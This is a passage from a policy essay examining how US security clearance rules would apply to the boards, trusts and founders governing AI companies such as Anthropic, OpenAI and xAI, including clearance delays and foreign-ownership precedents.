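Trustees also learn more than ordinary shareholders do. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Earlier versions of its safety policy called for sending trustees reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before a release. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

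On the other side, Popular AI notes that the prospectus states that neither the trust nor its trustees have authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee cannot give an engineer an order or manage a classified contract. The test also applies to the company's "officials", and a trustee has no post at Anthropic. Nobody suggests investigating the pension funds that own Lockheed Martin shares, although the company's shareholders elect its entire board.

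The argument against listing the trustees seems stronger. The trust holds the power to elect directors, not Bernanke or Stubbs personally, and officials already have a procedure for owners that are entities. They could exclude the trust and leave its trustees off Anthropic's list. The comparison with pension funds is imperfect, though, because five trustees can settle a matter in one meeting, while thousands of scattered shareholders rarely act together.

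Anthropic's board could also sign that exclusion more honestly than OpenAI's. OpenAI's safety committee can block a model's release on the day the company decides on it. If Anthropic's trustees object to a decision, they usually have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them, and any new directors then have to win a board vote.

The trust's reported power to block decisions could change this. That power may just be the advance notice, which gives the trust time to act through its directors. Neither that nor a veto over selling the company would matter much to DCSA. But if the trust could veto the transfer of a model to an agency, it could delay a classified contract, and Anthropic would have the same problem as OpenAI.

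### Seven founders in one LLC

DCSA's handbook rarely allows an LLC to exclude its managers from the clearance requirement. If the seven founders run the Founder LLC together, all seven would seem to need clearances under that guidance.

The guidance probably does not apply to the Founder LLC. It is for an LLC that wants its own facility clearance, whereas the Founder LLC would be an owner of the company that wanted one. If officials exclude the Founder LLC, no founder needs a clearance simply for being a member. The Amodeis would need clearances for their posts at Anthropic, and the other five would need them only if they had executive authority over the company or worked on classified projects.

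The filing leaves Ben Mann out of the voting group, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Officials would judge him only on his job, so the title of founder matters little here.

Officials could take a stricter view and refuse to exclude the LLC because it holds 50.1% of the votes. The number of clearances would then depend on how the LLC makes decisions. The other founders can outvote any single founder, and the handbook allows for exceptions when there are several managers. When a company has no chair, DCSA asks that a majority of its directors be cleared. By analogy, it might accept clearances for four founders, the number that can direct the vote, but no published guidance settles this. A founder who was not a US citizen could not be one of the four.

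The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares the founders' share with the arrangement at Palantir, a software contractor whose founders keep control through a special class of stock. Palantir does a great deal of classified work, so this kind of share evidently does not rule out a facility clearance. Palantir is only a partial precedent, though, because it has no trust that elects most of its board.

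### Removing a director without knowing the reasons

Exclusion would leave the trustees with their power to remove directors but without some of the information they need to use it well.

Suppose one of the trust's directors has a clearance and sits on the safety committee. An agency shows the committee classified evidence that a foreign government is using a powerful hacking tool against American hospitals. The director votes to give the agency a new model before Anthropic has finished its usual tests. The trustees learn only that the director voted to cut the tests short. When they ask why, the director can answer that the reason is classified.

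A careless director could give this answer just as easily, so the trustees may be wrong to accept it. But if they reject it, they may remove a director for a decision they would have supported had they seen the evidence. The replacement would probably arrive without a clearance, so the committee would know less for months.

The NISPOM does not forbid such a removal, and the removal would not endanger the facility clearance, since no rule requires an ordinary director to be cleared. The result is normal in one sense, because Lockheed's shareholders likewise vote each year on the members of its classified committee without knowing what the committee has seen.

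It is more troubling at Anthropic because the company created the trust to hold directors to account at such moments. A pension fund bases its votes on the share price and the dividend, which are public. The trustees are supposed to judge whether directors struck the right balance between safety, profit and the public benefit, and in this example the facts they need to do so are secret. Directors would know this, and one who wanted to keep the seat would be tempted to vote for whatever looked most cautious to someone who had not seen the evidence.

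### Possible remedies

Clearing all the trustees is the most direct solution, but Anthropic may not be able to do it. A contractor can put forward only its own staff and the key people whom officials identify, and the better reading of the rules is that trustees are neither. If DCSA agreed to list them, company employees would have to report adverse information about the people who oversee the company. A trustee's one-year term might also expire before a difficult investigation ended. The government could also weaken the trust by refusing or revoking a clearance, a decision that courts will barely review.

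Clearing a single trustee would be more manageable. The University of Illinois does something like this with one member of its board. The cleared trustee could tell the others, in general terms, whether a director's explanation was honest. Stubbs may already hold a clearance through JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. Even so, Anthropic could not brief him unless he also had official approval and a need to know about its contract.

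An agency could instead brief a trustee directly, under its own authority. This would avoid the sponsorship problem, but the agency would be the customer whose project was in dispute, and it could decide what to leave out.

The best option is probably to clear at least two of the directors whom the trust elects and have them oversee classified work as a committee. Liddell and Narasimhan already have the right assignment. Officials can clear directors as key management personnel without stretching the rule, and the Amodeis would no longer be the only directors who knew about the work. The trustees would still have to rely on the committee, but they could ask one member about another's judgment, and they could adopt a policy of doing so before removing anyone over a classified decision. The agency would also have to agree to what the committee could tell the trustees in unclassified form.

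The trust could make its exclusion more convincing by giving up the power to remove cleared directors, but that would be a mistake. A director could then prevent the trustees from removing them by obtaining a clearance, and if all four did so, the trust would have little control left.

None of these remedies would work well if the government classified Anthropic's model weights and test results. Trustees would have to judge directors mostly on products the company had already released. The founders who build the models would need clearances to continue. A founder who failed to get one could lose access to the research while keeping a vote in the LLC that helps choose the board.

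### The Pentagon dispute and the need for a sponsor

These rules matter only once a government office or a cleared contractor sponsors a company. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon shows how a company can lose that support. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February, President Trump told agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

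The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On August 27 a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic's separate challenge under the other law, Law360 reported.

A supply-chain designation makes it harder for a company to find a sponsor for a facility clearance, though it does not cancel an existing one or decide anyone's personal clearance. A Pentagon office that may not buy from a company has no reason to sponsor it, and a defense contractor would hesitate to bring that company into a classified project. Amazon, which runs secret computing services for intelligence agencies and has invested in Anthropic, would otherwise be a natural sponsor. A company that already had a facility clearance could also lose it eventually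 if no customer still needed it to have access. In either case, Anthropic could clear both Amodeis, properly exclude the trust and still have no classified work.

In the dispute, government lawyers argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. Officials who believe that about the company's managers would probably be skeptical of a resolution promising that its trustees would cause no adverse effects, since Anthropic chose those trustees to protect its mission.

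Anthropic could get the California court to examine the government's motive because the Pentagon had acted through procurement law. If officials had instead refused to clear its chief executive, *Egan* would have been an obstacle to judicial review, and a court might never have considered the question of retaliation.

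## Whether the rule would change who can govern an AI company

The clearance rule could keep some people out of certain posts at an AI company, leave others in their positions with less information, and lead boards to choose members who hold clearances or could easily get them. The regulation and the practice of existing boards are good evidence for the first two effects. There is much less evidence that boards would choose different members, partly because the labs already recruit from the security services without any such rule.

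### How many posts are at stake

Suppose OpenAI Group, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, each held or sought a facility clearance. For each company, the table counts the seats on the board and on the bodies above it, plus the two security posts. For SpaceX, it also counts the head of xAI. The numbers are inferences from the companies' documents and government guidance, and no published DCSA decision confirms them.

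| Company | Clearance required | Could be excluded | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | 4: chief executive, chair, two security posts | 7 directors | 2: safety committee members who sit only on the foundation's board |
| Anthropic | 4: chief executive, chair, two security posts | 5 board seats, one vacant in October | 10: five trustee seats, five founders who are not directors |
| SpaceX | 4: Musk as chief executive and chair, the president, two security posts | 7 directors | 1: head of xAI, if officials processed it separately |
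| Total | 12 | 19 | 13 |

Half of the twelve required clearances are for security staff, whom a company can hire with clearances in mind. The rule would therefore close about two leadership posts at each company to anyone the government would not clear. Most of the uncertainty is at Anthropic, where the strictest reading of the rule would raise the number of clearances from four to fourteen. Reed Hastings, its lead independent director, might also need a clearance if he presides when the chair is absent.

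### People who could not hold a post

The bar on noncitizens is the most certain effect, because it is in the regulation itself, which allows only rare exceptions. A lab led by a noncitizen would have to give someone else final authority over its operations, put its classified work in a subsidiary, or forgo that work. The bar on an uncleared chair is less firm, because only guidance requires the chair to be cleared, and Montana's regents proposed to exclude their chair.

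It is much harder to estimate how many American candidates would fail. Published decisions give no refusal rate for executives, and the best-known cases had different outcomes. William Greene lost his access and his job, while Musk got a Top Secret clearance. There is also no way to count the people who would pass but would refuse to apply because they would not want to give investigators a list of their debts and foreign friends.

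### What a quick replacement would cost

A board can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, but clearing the successor takes more than six months on average. Contractor employees now wait an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to DCSA figures that ClearanceJobs reported in 2026. Adjudication now takes longer than investigation at both levels. For Top Secret, DCSA spends 20 days starting the case, 97 investigating and 126 deciding. For Secret, it spends 21, 59 and 117 days.

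The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the federal body that oversees vetting reform, gives much shorter times of 60 days for the category that includes Top Secret investigations and 40 days for the one that includes Secret. Those figures cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. An executive with investments in several countries could easily be among them. DCSA reportedly took more than two years over Musk's Top Secret clearance.

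Temporary exclusion lets the new chief executive start work in the meantime. Officials can also grant temporary eligibility, usually for up to a year, if they have found nothing against the person. Under the eCFR text, they can withdraw it if they find something later, and the person cannot appeal because a withdrawal does not count as a denial. Temporary eligibility may be of little use for the most secret work, since the agencies that control special access programs decide for themselves whether to accept it.

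OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023 shows how poorly these timescales suit a board that is acting quickly. The directors dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday, named two interim successors by Sunday night, and agreed to bring him back late the following Tuesday. If OpenAI had held a facility clearance, the board would have needed a temporary exclusion for each successor who lacked a personnel clearance, and no investigation would have finished before the next change of chief executive. A subordinate might have known more about the classified contracts than either successor. A company could tolerate that for a weekend, but eight months of it would be a serious weakness, especially if the board had dismissed the previous chief executive over those contracts.

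The delay also favors candidates whom the government has already vetted. According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA takes up to two days to approve the transfer of a currently vetted person within the Defense Department. A general who retired years ago might not qualify for such a transfer, and a transfer to a company might take longer. Still, a board might well choose a candidate who could start fully informed within weeks over one who knew more about AI but would need eight months.

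### People who would keep their seats but lose information

Universities and defense contractors already keep classified information from many of their directors, so an AI company that took on classified work would almost certainly have some directors without access to it.

The evidence of harm is much weaker. Public records show whom a board excluded but not whether the exclusion led it to miss a problem. A failure in a classified project might be classified too, so the absence of known failures is not very reassuring. The best reason to expect harm at an AI lab is theoretical. Its directors need to know what its models can do and who uses them, and the government could classify either.

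Officials also seem to be keeping more information about AI from the public. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on a federal process that could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, though many of its details remain confidential. Unlike classification, this ordinary confidentiality need not keep a director from seeing a document, because the company and the government can agree to let the board read it.

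### Recruitment without a rule

The labs have hired people with defense and intelligence careers at every level, but only a few of them have governing power. Paul Nakasone, who used to run the National Security Agency, has a vote on both of OpenAI's boards. Richard Fontaine has a vote on Anthropic's trust. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it cited his work at the National Security Council and the State Department and his four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, said this experience would help the trustees guide the company through AI's effects on global security.

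Advisers are more numerous. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council of eleven former senators and senior officials. Its task is to help the United States and closely allied democracies keep "enduring technological advantages", partly by finding uses for AI in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. One member, Roy Blunt, served on the Senate's intelligence committee. ExecutiveBiz also lists David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency; and Jill Hruby, who ran the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The announcement describes an advisory role, so the members have no vote on who runs Anthropic.

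Staff recruitment has a more practical purpose. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. If either company needed a facility security officer or insider threat official, these people would be obvious candidates.

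All this recruitment makes it hard to tell what a clearance rule would add. If OpenAI obtained a facility clearance and then appointed another retired general, the rule might be the reason, or OpenAI might want more of the kind of expertise Nakasone already provides. Either explanation could also account for the many former officials on the boards of RAND and the Aerospace Corporation. Lockheed's classified committee is the clearest case of directors being chosen for their clearances, because its charter requires them. A lab would probably choose members of a cleared committee partly for their clearances too, but it is much more speculative that the whole board would change.

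Jacob Davis objects to the recruitment itself in Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026). He focuses on Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security and is the North American executive director of the Trilateral Commission, a private group of officials, executives and academics. Davis sees the appointment as part of an "increasing coalescence" of Anthropic, the effective altruism movement and the national security establishment. Anthropic says that the trustees protect the interests of the people its conduct affects, who could be everyone alive if its view of AI is right. Davis infers what Anthropic thinks those interests are from its choice of trustees.

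His facts support a narrower conclusion than the one in his headline. Fontaine is one of four sitting trustees, and a security career does not make someone obedient to the current administration. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026 despite having advisers and trustees with security backgrounds. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the company's case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

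But Davis is right that people can share assumptions without taking orders. People who have spent their careers working for American advantage over rivals may naturally assume that this advantage is good for humanity, which is debatable. A clearance rule would make his criticism more pressing, because if only some trustees could learn the classified facts, they would probably be the ones with security careers, and the other trustees would have to rely on those colleagues' judgment.

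### Directors whom the government approves

American-owned contractors choose their own directors, but foreign-owned ones often need government approval for some of theirs. That makes foreign-owned contractors the closest precedent for an AI company whose board the government helped to select.

The number of directors the government must approve depends on how much power the foreign owner has. If the owner has a minority stake and a right to a board seat, the company needs at least one approved outside director. If the owner controls the company, a special security agreement lets the owner keep representatives on the board, but the outside directors must outnumber them. The usual board in DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* has three outside directors, one or two cleared officers and one or two representatives of the owner. Under a proxy agreement, the owner has no representatives on the board.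 Three proxy holders vote the owner's shares, sit on the board and elect any other directors.

Outside directors and proxy holders must be US citizens living in the United States, hold clearances at the company's level, and be "completely disinterested", with no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or its owner. This last condition protects against divided loyalties, but it would rule out some of the people who know an AI lab best. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, would be ineligible there unless officials made an exception.

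The owner nominates these directors and DCSA approves them. In *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018), DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, explained how it intended to assess nominees. It would consider their experience in government, including the intelligence agencies, and in business, security and the company's technology. It required no particular background and warned that a board made up entirely of security experts might comply fully with the agreement while the business failed. It also expected to reject most nominees who already sat on more than three other boards.

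The Defense Security Service could not veto the company's other directors, but it planned to consider their skills when judging a nominee. It also planned to rescind its approval of an outside director who was no longer doing the job effectively, after giving notice and a chance to respond. The paper describes intentions from 2018, so it is only partial evidence of how DCSA uses its discretion today.

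Once approved, these directors vote on ordinary business and serve on a permanent government security committee with the board's cleared officers. The committee's chair must agree before management can appoint or replace the facility security officer. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year and receives an annual report on any violations of the agreement. Under DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, the directors must also make sure that DCSA is told of known attempts to violate the agreement.

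Because the directors can report directly to the government, they are hard to dismiss. Brower and Capito, two lawyers, warn in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (2025) that an outside director whom the owner tries to remove may complain to the government about improper control. The same protection would be attractive at a founder-controlled AI lab, where an independent director can otherwise lose their seat for asking awkward questions.

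But the government approves these directors to keep a foreign owner away from American secrets and classified work, and the arrangement does not require them to judge whether the company's products are safe. Its legal basis is also specific to foreign influence, so officials could not use these provisions to install directors at an American-owned lab merely because its models were powerful. Congress or the President would have to create a separate authority for that.

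### Proposals to clear people at AI labs

The best-known proposal for clearances at AI labs concerns researchers. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called for extreme vetting and security clearances for the people who build the most advanced models, as part of a much larger plan to protect the work from spies. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House to speed up clearances for people in the industry and to set up classified channels for warning labs about threats. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum offered only help with vetting.

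None of the three specifies which directors, trustees or owners would need clearances. Without that detail, a government in a hurry might simply apply the NISPOM to the labs, including the rules about chairs and parent companies that officials wrote for ordinary contractors, even if the proposal's supporters had been thinking only about engineers.

### Arguments for requiring clearances

Supporters can argue that people who govern a dangerous technology should see the best evidence about it. If an intelligence agency knows that criminals are using a lab's model to attack hospitals, the people who decide on the model's next release ought to know too. This is a good argument for clearing directors, but officials could satisfy the present rule at Anthropic without clearing any independent directors. Anyone who wants better oversight should explicitly ask for independent directors to be cleared.

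Clearances could also help labs defend themselves. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that people using false identities have been trying to get jobs there, and the Financial Times reported that even senior vice presidents at Meta need permission to enter its Superintelligence Lab's building, according to Constantin. A director who had read the intelligence behind such precautions could judge whether the company was spending enough on them. But the head of security needs the details more than a director does, and an unclassified warning that a particular site or team was a target would often be enough for the board.

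Another argument is about accountability. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* discusses the White House's reported request that Anthropic not widen access to its Mythos model, and concludes that government involvement is not necessarily bad because such models appear to have capabilities that matter to national security. If so, it seems odd to investigate a junior engineer on a classified project but not the person who controls the model. The rule also stops the chief executive from passing final accountability to a security manager.

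The weakness in this argument is that the vetting does not test whether someone is fit to run an AI lab. None of the thirteen guidelines that adjudicators use covers whether a chief executive would release a dangerous model to beat a competitor. A clearance also does not guarantee good behavior afterward, as the allegations about Musk's unreported meetings suggest. The investigation could still reveal a foreign government's hold over a lab's leader, which would be well worth knowing.

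### Arguments against

The most obvious drawback is a smaller pool of candidates. Many leading AI researchers are not US citizens, and few people of any nationality understand both the technology and the work of a board. The effect would be modest under the present rule, since a foreign expert could remain on the board as an excluded director. People without security careers can also get clearances, as Lockheed's committee shows. The effect would be much larger if the government classified model weights and test results.

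A more serious objection is that the rule would make a lab dependent on the executive branch. President Trump revoked security clearances in 2025, so a lab would have to expect that an administration might use its chief executive's clearance to pressure the board. *It Will Feel Like Tuesday*, a February 2026 opinion piece in Diplomatic Courier, compares Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and later lost his clearance. In the piece's account, the government no longer needed Oppenheimer's judgment once it had the weapon.

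The clearance rule would leave an AI lab's chief executive more exposed than Oppenheimer was. The board that heard his case in 1954 called him loyal but still recommended against restoring his clearance. He lost his influence over nuclear policy but went on directing the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research center in Princeton. That job did not require a clearance. Under the rule, the chief executive's job would, so a similar decision by the government could threaten it.

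Someone could object that giving the government another way to pressure AI companies would hardly matter, because it can already pressure them heavily. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the administration was dictating which organizations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

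This form of pressure is more unusual than the reply implies. A court can examine the government's motive in a procurement dispute, as one did for Anthropic, but will rarely do so in a clearance dispute. The pressure would also fall on one person rather than the company, and a board might find it easier to replace that person than to fight. These are reasons to give Congress's protection to lab leaders before requiring them to hold clearances.

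The last objection is that the rule could weaken the people whom the labs appointed to put safety first, such as OpenAI's foundation directors and Anthropic's trustees, by keeping some of the evidence from them. Supporters of clearances can answer that a lab could have a few independent directors cleared and prepare unclassified summaries for everyone else. That would help a great deal if the cleared directors were willing to disagree with management and the agency approved honest summaries. But both conditions depend on people whom the trustees do not control, and a trustee who received a bland summary could not tell whether the project was harmless or the agency had removed the worrying part.
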